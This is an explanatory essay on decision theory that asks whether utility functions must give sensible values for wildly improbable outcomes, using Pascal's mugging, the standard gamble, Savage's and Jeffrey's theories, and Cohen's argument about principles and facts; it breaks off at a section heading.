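# Should a utility function be judged by what one would care about in a situation, however improbable it is?

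## The question and the terms it uses

Decision theory studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. On its standard account, an agent needs two sets of numbers: a utility for each possible outcome, which measures how good it would be, and a probability, which measures how likely it is. The agent then picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. People who accept this account still disagree about whether the utilities have to be right for every outcome. For example, they dispute whether a set of utilities that works well for decisions about umbrellas, careers and hospital budgets must also assign the right number to a universe with 10^30 people in it.

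Suppose the director of a foundation has money for one last grant. She is certain that a vaccination campaign would save 1,000 lives. Another project would save 10^30 lives if it worked, far more people than have ever lived, but she puts the chance of success at one in 10^20. Her deputy tells her to ask first how much she would care about 10^30 lives if they really depended on her decision, and then to multiply that value by the probability. Her treasurer thinks the question is pointless because nobody will ever be in a position to save 10^30 people. He says a way of valuing outcomes is good enough if it gives sensible answers about thousands and billions of lives.

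The deputy holds the all-cases view: how much one would care about an outcome if it arose settles its utility, whatever its probability. The treasurer holds the plausible-cases view: a utility function need only be right for situations that could plausibly occur. (Both names are labels of convenience.)

The argument for judging utilities without regard to probability is that probabilities already account for how unlikely something is, so an agent who also lowers the utility of unlikely things counts the same fact twice. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states that in judging how desirable something is, "we should bracket its probability". Unlikely outcomes also enter into ordinary decisions, each with a small weight, so a badly wrong utility for one of them could lead someone to make a bad choice today.

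The treasurer can grant that being unlikely does not make a thing any less good. His point is about what a utility function is for. People build one from judgments about cases they understand, and when they extend it to 10^30 lives, they go far beyond any case they could check it against. If the function goes wrong only in situations nobody will ever face, he thinks the error does no harm and is no reason to give up a function that otherwise works.

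### Outcomes, utilities and expected utility

An outcome here means a full description of how things turn out, in every respect the agent cares about. Leaving something out can make reasonable behaviour look incoherent. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Emily cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one more or less at random, and then turns down £1 to swap it for the blue. No utility function fits both choices if outcomes include only which mug she ends up with, but one does if they also include whether she gave up something she owned. Similarly, "10^30 people live" is only part of an outcome, because it omits how well they live and what else exists.

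A utility function gives each outcome a number, but philosophers and decision theorists disagree about what the number measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* recounts that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took it to be pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today take it to measure preference, including preferences between gambles, while John Broome takes it to measure what is objectively better. The dispute between the deputy and the treasurer arises on any of these readings, since one can ask what a person would prefer in an improbable situation or what would be better there.

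The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over outcomes, of probability times utility:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The theory recommends the act with the highest total.

Which act has the highest expected utility depends on both the order in which U ranks the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If being dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10, then taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility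 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The result changes because the step from wet to encumbered is equal to the step from encumbered to free in the first case, but half as large in the second.

The unit and the zero point, however, are arbitrary. Doubling all the original utilities and adding 7 changes the totals from 5 and 4 to 17 and 15, but the same option still has the higher total. A utility function is fixed only up to these two choices, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

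A utility function is bounded if its values never go above some fixed number or below another. Rescaling the function doesn't change whether it is bounded, so boundedness is a fact about the agent's preferences and can be described in terms of choices. If an agent's utility has no upper bound, then for any good thing and any probability above zero, there is some prize so great that the agent would give up the good thing for that probability of the prize. If the utility is bounded, some probabilities are too small for any prize to be worth giving up the good thing for.

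An unbounded utility function has no upper limit, but every value it assigns can still be finite, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one. A function can also be unbounded and have diminishing returns, the idea, dating back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, that an extra ducat is worth less to a rich man than to a pauper. For example, a function that adds one unit of utility each time the number of lives multiplies by ten has steeply diminishing returns, but it eventually exceeds any given limit.

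Linear utility is the stronger hypothesis that n copies of a good thing are worth n times as much as one copy, whatever else exists. The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so these values are measured from a baseline, normally the outcome in which none of the copies exist. Hardly anyone thinks utility is linear in money or biscuits. Linearity is much more appealing for lives, because it seems callous to value saving the millionth person less than saving the first. If there is no limit to how many lives there could be, utility that is linear in lives is unbounded.

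Decision theorists have not settled whether utility is bounded. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* frames the issue as whether there could be an endless series of states, each better than the last by the same amount. If such a series is possible, utility has no upper bound. The textbook says there are arguments on both sides but doesn't resolve the question.

### Two functions that agree on every ordinary outcome

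In a numerical version of the foundation director's choice, option A saves 1,000 lives for certain, and option B saves 10^30 lives with probability 10^-20 and otherwise saves nobody. A linear utility function sets utility equal to the number of lives saved. A capped utility function does the same up to 10^15 lives and stays at 10^15 for any larger number.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 1,000 | 10^-20 × 10^30 = 10^10 |
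| Capped function | 1,000 | 10^-20 × 10^15 = 10^-5 |

Under the linear function, B is ten million times better than A, while under the capped function, A is a hundred million times better than B. Yet the two functions give the same number to every outcome in which up to 10^15 people are saved, which is more than 100,000 times the present population of the world. So no choice among outcomes in that range, or among gambles whose prizes all lie within it, could distinguish the two functions.

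The phrase "situations that could plausibly occur" can refer to outcomes or to choices, which is a problem for the treasurer. Even if it may be quite implausible that anyone will ever save 10^30 lives, it is quite plausible that someone will face a choice in which one option has a tiny probability of doing so. The director has such a proposal on her desk. If her utility function must give the right answer to that choice, it needs a suitable value for an outcome that will almost certainly never happen. The treasurer could reply that the probability is zero, in which case the outcome's value does not affect the sum. Or he could pick a cap on utility because it gives the answer he finds sensible, but the deputy will object that he is using his view of the gamble to set the utility, when the utility should determine his view of the gamble.

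The example also gives the treasurer some support. Any cap below 10^23 leads to option A, so he does not need to know exactly where the cap lies or how good 10^30 lives would be. The deputy's method makes the decision depend on a figure that nobody can check. Switching from one function to the other changes the value of option B by a factor of 10^15, entirely because of how the functions behave beyond the range where anyone has tested them.

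### Pascal's mugging

In the best-known case in this literature, a respectable theory of probability produces combinations like option B's probability of 10^-20 and prize of 10^30, and far more lopsided ones. The case is an answer to anyone who suspects that the figures in option B were rigged.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. A tower of four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, and a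 tower of five has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The mugger's number, with four arrows, is 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3), which is too large for any physical comparison to help.

The probability that the stranger is telling the truth depends on the agent's prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence. One well-known kind of prior, a complexity prior, makes Occam's razor precise by writing each hypothesis as a computer program and halving its probability for each extra bit of length. Solomonoff induction is the standard formal version. The stranger's story gets a low probability because a program that includes magic powers and a world outside ours is long. But the number of victims adds very little to the length, because a few lines of code can define 3↑↑↑↑3 and the prior doesn't depend on how long the program would take to run.

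So suppose the mugger first threatens ten people, then changes his mind and threatens 3↑↑↑↑3, and suppose the larger number takes 100 more bits to describe. His story becomes less probable by a factor of about 10^30, while the stakes grow by a factor beside which 10^30 is nothing. Making the whole story a million bits longer would not help either. In general, a short description can name a number far larger than the complexity prior can offset, and if utility is linear in lives, the product of probability and utility grows without limit. (One proposed remedy, the leverage penalty, lowers the prior probability that one can affect n people in proportion to n.)

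The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Yudkowsky thought the wager was easy to answer because there are endless possible gods, some of whom reward only atheists, and the infinite values on every side cancel. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025) gives a similar answer, that for any act one can imagine a god who rewards exactly that act with infinite utility, so every act looks equally good, even an obviously stupid one. Finite values don't cancel as easily. Readers of Yudkowsky's post asked why paying should make the deaths any less likely, since the stranger might just as well kill after getting the money. The reply was that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even the slightest imbalance is enough to favor paying.

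Nick Bostrom (2009), in a dialogue also called *Pascal's Mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise and used smaller numbers. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back several times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, and when the mugger raises the offer, he answers that larger promises are harder to believe. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal, who values happy days of life linearly and without limit, gives him one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^16) of having the powers and keeping his promise. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, an expected gain of 100 days. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, so he hands it over. If his utility had been capped at 10^12 happy days, the same promise would have been worth only one ten-thousandth of a day. With a cap of 10^17, it would still have been worth 10 days, so a bounded utility function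 prevents the loss only if the bound is low enough for the probability Pascal has conceded.

Both stories rely on magic, which makes them easy for the treasurer to dismiss. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a mugger who doesn't need magic. He sits in a pub and wants a pint, and he appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the tiny chance that an everyday act affects all of it.

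Yudkowsky, who devised the mugger example, wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but that he could not name the rule he was following. He had a practical reason to look for one. A person would dismiss the mugger, but an artificial agent that strictly followed a complexity prior and a linear utility function would let remote possibilities like the mugger's threat override everything else in its calculations.

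### Worth, likelihood and attention

Someone may refuse the mugger for different kinds of reasons. She may think that 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths would not be 3↑↑↑↑3 times as bad as one, which is a claim about the value of outcomes and belongs in the utility function. She may think that even these stakes do not outweigh the story's improbability. That is a claim about probability, and she can make it while caring about every life equally. Or she may think only that a busy person should not stop to work out the odds of every stranger's story. This is a policy about attention, and she can hold it without taking a position on value or probability. A related policy, never giving in to threats that anyone could make, is meant to prevent exploitation.

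"That's too far-fetched to matter" can express any of these, and people slide between them. If the director says it about option B, she might mean that 10^30 lives are worth hardly more than 10^15, that one in 10^20 overestimates the probability, or that she has forty other applications to read. In the last case, her policy may be a good one even if her utility is linear. But the effort of thinking can't fully justify the policy. If her utility has no bound, then for any finite effort spent estimating a tiny probability, some possible stakes are large enough to justify that effort. How much attention a remote possibility deserves therefore depends partly on the stakes, which the treasurer had hoped not to have to consider.

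## Measuring how much one would care, apart from how likely it is

The deputy wants the director to decide how much she would care about 10^30 lives before she looks at the odds. She needs a way to do this. If she asks herself how much those lives matter, she will get a vague impression of size, which her doubts about the project may already have shrunk. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, described a method that gives a number instead and keeps her doubts from affecting it. Frank Ramsey had suggested much the same thing in 1926.

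### The standard gamble

The method assigns utilities of 1 and 0 to the best and worst outcomes under consideration. For any outcome in between, the person imagines choosing between having it for certain and taking a gamble that gives her the best outcome with chance q and the worst one otherwise. She adjusts q until she is indifferent, and that q is the outcome's utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveler prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. Her actual chance of going to Bangkok doesn't affect this number.

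The director can do the same with three outcomes that differ only in whether a project saves 0, 10^15 or 10^30 people. The deputy offers her a choice between saving 10^15 people for certain and a gamble that saves 10^30 people with probability q and otherwise nobody. She takes the gamble at q = 0.9, refuses it at q = 0.1, and after some hesitation decides she is indifferent at q = 0.5. So for her, saving 10^30 people is twice as good as saving 10^15. With the linear function she would have been indifferent at q = 10^-15, and with the capped function only at q = 1.

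Suppose her utility is linear up to 10^15 lives. Then 10^30 lives are worth 2 × 10^15 to her. She brings in her real estimate of the project's chance of working, one in 10^20, only at this stage. It gives the project an expected utility of 2 × 10^-5, against 1,000 for the vaccines. If an expert later convinced her that the chance was one in a billion, the project's expected utility would rise to 2 million and she would fund it. Her answer to the deputy's question would stay the same, because the chance of 0.5 was part of an imaginary offer and did not depend on her beliefs about the project.

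A number from one imaginary choice is useful because it also applies to other gambles. Suppose a gamble gives outcome x with probability 0.3 and outcome y with probability 0.7, and the person has already judged x as good as a 0.5 chance of the best outcome and y as good as a 0.2 chance of it. If she may swap each outcome for its equivalent, the gamble is as good as a 0.29 chance of the best outcome (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2). Every gamble can be reduced to one such chance, which is its expected utility, and she should prefer the gamble with the higher one.

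Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. Completeness requires her to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them, though whether rationality demands this is a separate dispute. Transitivity requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. Continuity guarantees that some q exists for each outcome in between. Independence allows the swapping, because it requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, she likes a chance of B at least as much as the same chance of A when the rest of the gamble is the same.

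Most people would risk their lives for ten dollars by crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, though many doubt continuity at first because they think they would never take such a risk. Describing the preferences of someone who really would accept no risk at all takes more than one number per outcome. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* describes a theory that Melvin Hausner published in 1952, in which each outcome has a list of utilities and the later ones only break ties in the earlier ones.

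The method also assumes that the person doesn't care about the gambling itself. If the director thought it reckless to stake 10^15 lives on a coin toss, she would demand a higher q, and the result would reflect her view of recklessness as well as how much she cares about the lives. The usual remedy, which causes problems later, is to describe the outcomes in more detail, so that "nobody saved" and "nobody saved after a reckless gamble" count as different. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies this remedy to similar cases.

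It is also hard to compare 1,000 lives directly with 10^30. A person with linear utility would have to recognize that she is indifferent at q = 10^-27, and nobody has an intuition for so small a chance. She could instead go up in nine steps, comparing a thousand lives with a million, a million with a billion and so on up to 10^30, with q near 1/1,000 each time. If she says 1/500 at every step when 1/1,000 would be right, her final figure is too low by a factor of 2^9, or 512. The linear and capped functions differ by a factor of 10^15, so the method can still distinguish them. But it relies on her judging the last steps, which involve populations nobody has ever encountered, as soundly as the first.

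The treasurer can accept all of this and still hold his view. The theorem covers only gambles over a finite set of outcomes that somebody has chosen, so he can leave out 10^30 lives. The deputy needs a further reason to include them, and she has one here because a proposal on the director's desk offers a chance of exactly that outcome. To defend the all-cases view, she must also claim that a person has suitable preferences about every outcome, including those that no proposal has ever mentioned.

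### Savage's constant acts

The probabilities are given in von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles, but not in real decisions. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage tried to derive both the probabilities and the utilities from a person's preferences. If he succeeded, the deputy could work out separately, from the same preferences, what someone believes and what she cares about.

Savage divided a decision into states, outcomes and acts. A state is a way the world might be that the agent cannot control, such as rain. An act assigns an outcome to each state, so going for a stroll without an umbrella gives her a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't. We can infer her beliefs from her bets. If she would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, she must think heads more likely, provided the prize is worth the same to her either way.

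To measure utilities, Savage also needed constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. The constant act for "miserable wet stroll" gives a miserable wet stroll even when the sun shines. A person's preferences among such acts reveal how good she thinks the outcomes are, whatever she believes about the weather. This expresses the deputy's idea formally. The value of 10^30 saved lives is the value of an act that saves that many lives no matter what the world is like.

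Constant acts, which produce the same outcome in every state, are hard to take seriously. In a 1965 objection recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes argued that a constant act whose outcome is total bliss for everyone would have to produce it even in a state where a meteor wipes out the human race. In the director's case, the constant act would have to save 10^30 people even if the universe could never hold more than 10^20. Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, call the assumption that constant acts exist "highly problematic" and note that Savage did not list it among his postulates.

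The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a related problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published 1987). A man loves his wife, who is about to have an operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He is offered a choice between $100 if she survives and $100 if a fair coin lands heads. He prefers to bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him if she died. Under Savage's method, this preference would imply that he thinks survival is more likely than heads, which is false. One can try to give the prize a fixed value by describing it more fully, as "$100 and my wife alive", but Savage's method then requires an act that gives the man this prize in the state where his wife has died.

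Savage replied that the difficulty was real but that he accepted it. He saw his theory as a framework for handling a wide range of decisions, and he thought this justified some departure from common sense. He was even prepared to imagine that the wife dies, medically speaking, and that her husband still gets her back in good health.

The philosopher John Broome calls the general assumption the rectangular field assumption. It requires the agent to have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including combinations that could not occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so a proper description of the outcome must mention the weather. But if "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the assumption requires an act that produces it when the weather is cold.

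The problem grows quickly as one describes outcomes more fully, because a smaller share of the acts make sense. With two kinds of weather and two drinks, there are four outcomes and 4 × 4 = 16 acts, of which only four make sense. With ten kinds of weather, there are 20 outcomes and 20^10 acts, of which only one in ten billion makes sense. This is especially awkward for the all-cases view, which needs outcomes to be full descriptions of how things turn out. For example, a full description of 10^30 people's lives includes a universe with room for them.

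Some decision theorists, including James Dreier, think the nonsensical acts do little harm, and others have found ways to use fewer of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Richard Bradley obtained a similar result without Broome's assumption by adding structure elsewhere, and Gaifman and Liu showed that two distinct constant acts are essentially enough. That is far fewer than one for every outcome, but each of the two must still produce the same outcome in every state of the world.

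The deputy could also give up the impossible combinations and ask a more modest question. If the universe did have room for 10^30 people, how much better would it be to save them all than to save 10^15? This situation is improbable but not contradictory, and the standard gamble is one way to answer the question. But the question leaves open how values in a vast universe compare with values in a small one. The director needs that comparison because the project does good only if the universe is vast, while the vaccines work either way.

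### Desirability without impossible acts

Richard Jeffrey, in a theory he published in 1965, avoided impossible combinations by dropping the division into acts, states and outcomes. On his account people have both beliefs and desires about propositions, such as "it rains" or "the project saves 10^30 people", and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways in which p could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if p is true:

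Des(p) = Σ Des(p_i) × P(p_i | p)

Here the p_i are the different ways p could be true, exactly one of which holds if p is true, and P(p_i | p) is the probability of p_i given p.

Let p be "the project saves 10^30 people", and suppose the director distinguishes two ways for this to happen. The people might flourish, which has a desirability of 10, or they might have lives barely worth living, which has a desirability of 2. If she is 90 percent confident that they would flourish, given that the project works, then Des(p) = 10 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 9.2. If her confidence drops to 50 percent, Des(p) falls to 6. She cares about each outcome as much as she did before, but saving 10^30 people now seems less desirable to her because her beliefs have changed.

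The overall chance that the project works, however, doesn't affect how desirable its success is. If that chance is one in a thousand, success with flourishing has probability 0.0009 and success with drudgery 0.0001. If it is one in 10^20, the probabilities are 9 × 10^-21 and 10^-21. The ratio is nine to one in both cases, so the desirability is 9.2 in both. The deputy's claim that an outcome's improbability doesn't make it less desirable therefore holds in Jeffrey's theory too.

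Her claim needs two qualifications. The first is that it doesn't apply to outcomes with a probability of zero. P(p_i | p) is the probability that p_i and p are both true, divided by the probability of p. When p has probability zero, this is zero divided by zero, which has no value, so Jeffrey left such propositions out of the preference ordering. If the treasurer is certain that nobody could ever save 10^30 people, then how desirable he finds that outcome is undefined in this framework. It is defined if he gives the outcome even a probability of 10^-20, and he would find complete certainty hard to defend for a claim about the size of the universe.

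The other qualification is that beliefs drop out entirely only when p settles everything the agent cares about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls such a proposition a "concern". Every part of a concern has the same desirability, however one divides it, so the weights make no difference to the average. "10^30 people are saved" is far from being a concern, and nobody could write a description of 10^30 lives detailed enough to be one. When the deputy asks the director how much she would care, the director has to use her beliefs to fill in what such a world would be like. Her answer may leave out the odds of the project and still depend heavily on other probabilities.

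Jeffrey's theory also gives a weaker result than Savage's. In the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences meeting Jeffrey's conditions fit some combination of probabilities and desirabilities, but in general they fit many. Suppose someone thinks a good future and a bad one equally likely and gives them desirabilities of 1 and -1. Someone else who is 75 percent confident of the good future and gives the same futures desirabilities of 1 and -3 would rank every proposition in the same order. The average desirability is zero in both cases. Preferences alone therefore can't determine whether a person thinks the two futures equally likely or expects the good one and minds the bad one three times as much.

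The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general recipe, which is to set the zero point so that the average desirability is zero, choose a number λ, and multiply the probability of each proposition by 1 + λ × Des. The desirabilities then change to match. In the example, λ is 1/2. The choice of λ is limited because the new probabilities can't be negative. If desirabilities are unbounded both above and below, every λ except zero would make some probability negative, so only one set of probabilities fits. Bounded utility therefore has an unexpected drawback in Jeffrey's framework, because different combinations of probabilities and desirabilities can fit the same preferences.

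### Different beliefs, same choices

Savage's theorem yields a single set of probabilities only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. A person's choices cannot confirm that she values things this way, so the theorem only seems to avoid this problem. Suppose we multiply all her utilities in one state by a positive number c, divide that state's probability by c, and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The products of probability and utility keep the same proportions, so all her choices stay the same.

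In the following case, a foundation chooses between a safe grant, which does the same amount of good in any universe, and a risky one, which pays off only if the universe is vast. Setting c = 1/4 turns the first description into the second. The utilities in the vast universe fall to a quarter of their original values, and its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The small universe also has 0.8, so when the two probabilities are rescaled so that they sum to 1, each becomes 0.5.

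| | Small universe | Vast universe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First description: probability** | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Safe grant | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky grant | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| **Second description: probability** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Safe grant | 10 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Risky grant | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

Both expected utilities are smaller by a factor of 1.6, so the risky grant's is still higher by the same proportion. The ratio would also stay the same for any other pair of grants. The first description fits someone who thinks a vast universe is fairly unlikely and cares about its inhabitants as much as about anyone else. The second fits someone who thinks it is as likely as not and cares a quarter as much about what happens there. Both people would make the same choices, so an observer could not tell from their choices which was which.

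*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) gives a short general proof that probabilities can be changed if utilities are changed to match. If a state has probability p, one can replace it with any other positive probability q and multiply the utilities in that state by p/q, and the product of probability and utility stays the same. One could therefore assign the same probabilities to everybody who satisfies Savage's axioms, however differently they behave, and attribute all their differences to what they care about. Baccelli adds that stricter axioms of the same kind would not prevent this.

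Baccelli also shows that we cannot tell from an agent's choices whether they give a state zero probability or value every outcome in it equally. If the foundation's treasurer were certain that the universe is small, they would make the same grants as a treasurer who thought it may well be vast but didn't care what happened in a vast one. Their grants would therefore not reveal whether they held a belief about physics or a troubling attitude to other people.

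This weakens the deputy's charge that the treasurer double counted. If she has only his choices to go on, she cannot show that he counted the improbability twice. He may have counted it once, and she may be attributing part of its effect to his probabilities and part to his utilities when he would divide it differently.

However, rescaling multiplies all the utilities within a state by the same number, so it cannot turn a linear function into a capped one. Suppose both treasurers knew that the universe was vast and could either save 10^15 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 10^30. Anyone with linear utility would gamble, whatever the value of c, and anyone with the capped function would refuse. Choices therefore reveal the shape of a utility function within a state, but they don't determine the exchange rate between states, and the director's original problem depends on that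 rate. With linear utility, her project was ten million times better than the vaccines. If she cared less than one ten-millionth as much about what happens in the worlds where it succeeds, she would fund the vaccines, just like someone who cared fully but put the project's chances below one in 10^27.

Fixing the exchange rate requires information from another source. In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed also asking people what they would prefer if the states had certain stipulated probabilities. Stipulating probabilities is the essential feature of the standard gamble too. If the husband in Aumann's example tells us what he would choose if his wife's chances were 90 percent, and what he would choose if they were 10 percent, we can work out how much less the money means to him without her. James Joyce's approach, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,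 starts from the agent's judgments of which events are more likely as well as her preferences.

Both approaches use evidence other than actual choices. Economists who identify preference with choice find this hard to accept, and may conclude that the deputy's question didn't refer to anything real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgment that explains a person's choices. On that view, the director can have an opinion about 10^30 lives that no real choice would ever reveal, and the deputy can learn it by asking her.

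### Probability as a measure of caring

If we can infer only the product of belief and caring from people's choices, some of what they call probability might really be caring. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory, suggested this about the probabilities of whole possible worlds. The idea makes most sense to someone who thinks that all possible worlds exist, as in the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure is real. It would then be odd to ask how likely a world is to be the real one. But an agent still has to weigh the effects of her acts in different worlds against each other, and the weights she uses can express how much she cares about each world.

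In one version she takes her weights from a complexity prior, so a world that takes 120 bits to describe counts about a millionth as much as one that takes 100. She adds up weight times utility just as she would add up probability times utility, so she acts like someone who treats that prior as probabilities. But she cannot follow the deputy's advice to set probability aside and ask how much she would care, because her weights are already part of how much she cares. The treasurer's remark that far-fetched worlds don't matter would be literally true of her, since she gives those worlds little weight.

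The same idea can apply to places and people within a single world. Suppose each experience has a measure, which is its share of some fixed total, and the world's value is the sum of how good each experience is times its measure. If the total measure is 1 and no experience has a value above 1, the world's value cannot exceed 1, however many people it contains. This keeps much of the appeal of linear utility, because helping twice the measure of people is always twice as good, but utility is bounded and expected utilities are always finite.

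Pascal's mugger fares worse against an agent like this. Suppose the agent thinks her own measure is 10^-100, and the mugger claims to have power over people with 3↑↑↑↑3 times as much measure. Total measure is only 1, so if he is telling the truth, her own measure must be far smaller than she thought. He could have power over at most 10^100 times the measure she believes she has, and adding more arrows to his number does not raise the stakes. She can keep her money if she thinks his story is sufficiently less likely than one in 10^100. This is still demanding, because a complexity prior gives a probability of about 10^-100 to a hypothesis that takes 332 bits to describe, and a story about magic powers might take fewer.

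All this depends on where the measure comes from. It could be a physical fact, as if reality were in limited supply and some experiences got more of it than others. That would be an obvious reason to care more about the experiences with a larger share. But the evidence for such a fact is weak, so an agent who relies on it still has to decide what she would want if it were false. She might answer that her values if the fact holds and her values if it doesn't are two moral outlooks with no common scale, and that accepting linear utility in one doesn't commit her to it in the other.

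Or the measure might have no basis in reality and record only how much the agent cares about each place. The objection is that she then has no reason to care more about one place than another. If two people in different parts of the universe are suffering equally, and neither is more real than the other, it seems arbitrary to count one a thousand times as much because that person's location has a shorter description. In an infinite universe that is the same everywhere, description length can't favor any place, because no finite description picks one out.

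A defender can reply that people already rely on simplicity in deciding what matters. With a complicated enough code, one could interpret a city's changing traffic lights as the thoughts of a person in pain, but nobody worries about that person. If needing an elaborate interpretation can make a supposed mind matter less, perhaps needing an elaborate description of where the mind is can too. The defender may add that an agent must use some measure, since she cannot care equally about infinitely many places and still compare one act with another. That is true if she adds up value place by place. She could do without the measure by giving up linear utility, but she would then have to explain how the value of a whole universe depends on what happens in its parts.

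## Whether moral principles must hold in unrealistic cases

Moral philosophers have had much the same dispute as the deputy and the treasurer, but about principles such as "keep your promises" or "do whatever makes people happiest". To test a principle, they often invent a case in which following it would be monstrous. The principle's defenders often answer that the case will never arise.

Slavery is a standard example. Utilitarianism requires people to produce as much happiness as possible, so it seems to justify slavery if slavery would do that. Johannsen's *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* recounts how the political philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished two objections. One critic fears that a utilitarian society might someday have to introduce slavery. Good evidence that slavery will never maximize happiness would reassure her. Another critic says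 that even if slavery did maximize happiness, that would not be a good reason to introduce it. The same evidence doesn't answer her objection, which is about what utilitarianism implies in a case that she may agree will never happen.

### Cohen on facts and principles

Cohen (2003), in *Facts and principles*, argued that a person's most basic principles do not depend on any facts. By a principle he meant a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do, and by a fact he meant any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. As Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets it out, the argument has three premises:

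1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. That explanation includes or implies a more basic principle, which a person would still hold if she stopped believing the fact.
3. The chain of more basic principles comes to an end.

It follows that anyone who bases a principle on a fact also holds some principle that rests on no fact at all.

Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, work through one of Cohen's examples. Someone believes that we should keep our promises because people can safely pursue their projects only when others keep promises. Asked why that matters, she says that we ought to help people pursue their projects. She would still believe this if she learned that people could pursue their projects just as well without promises. Perhaps she believes it because of another fact, that people can be happy only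 if they pursue projects of their own. That fact matters to her because she thinks we should promote people's happiness. If she has no further fact to support that principle, the chain of justification ends there.

Cohen gave two reasons for thinking that such chains end. An endless chain would require infinitely many principles, and few people believe there are that many. Also, a person who could never finish explaining why she held a principle would not really know why she held it, and Cohen's claim covers only people who clearly grasp their reasons. He supported the second premise of his argument by challenging his opponents to find a fact that supports a principle without the help of a more basic principle.

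Some readers of Bertram's essay compared Cohen's argument to Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise. The tortoise refuses to draw a conclusion until Achilles adds the rule of inference as a premise, then demands a rule for using that rule, and so on forever. Cohen had already replied to this comparison. He said he was asking why a fact counts in favor of a principle, not asking anyone to complete a deduction, and his questions stop at a principle that no fact supports.

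The deputy can use this result. If a principle does not rest on facts, its defenders cannot appeal to facts to protect it, so, as Johannsen points out, they cannot dismiss a counterexample by calling it unrealistic or saying that we could avoid it in practice. If the treasurer holds, as a basic conviction, that each life saved is worth as much as the last, he has to accept what follows for 10^30 lives, however unlikely it is that anyone will save so many.

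But Cohen's argument does not determine which basic conviction he should hold. He could equally believe that no number of saved lives is worth more than 10^15, since the capped function refers to facts no more than the linear one does. He would only have to defend the cap as a claim about value, without relying on the claim that larger numbers never come up.

Cohen also accepted principles that need to work only in likely conditions. He called them rules of regulation, which a society adopts for their effects, as it might adopt a tax law. Choosing them well requires knowing the facts. He complained that philosophers confuse these rules with justice itself. He thought the question for political philosophy was "not what we should do but what we should think", even if the answer made no practical difference.

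### Rawls, Pogge and Miller

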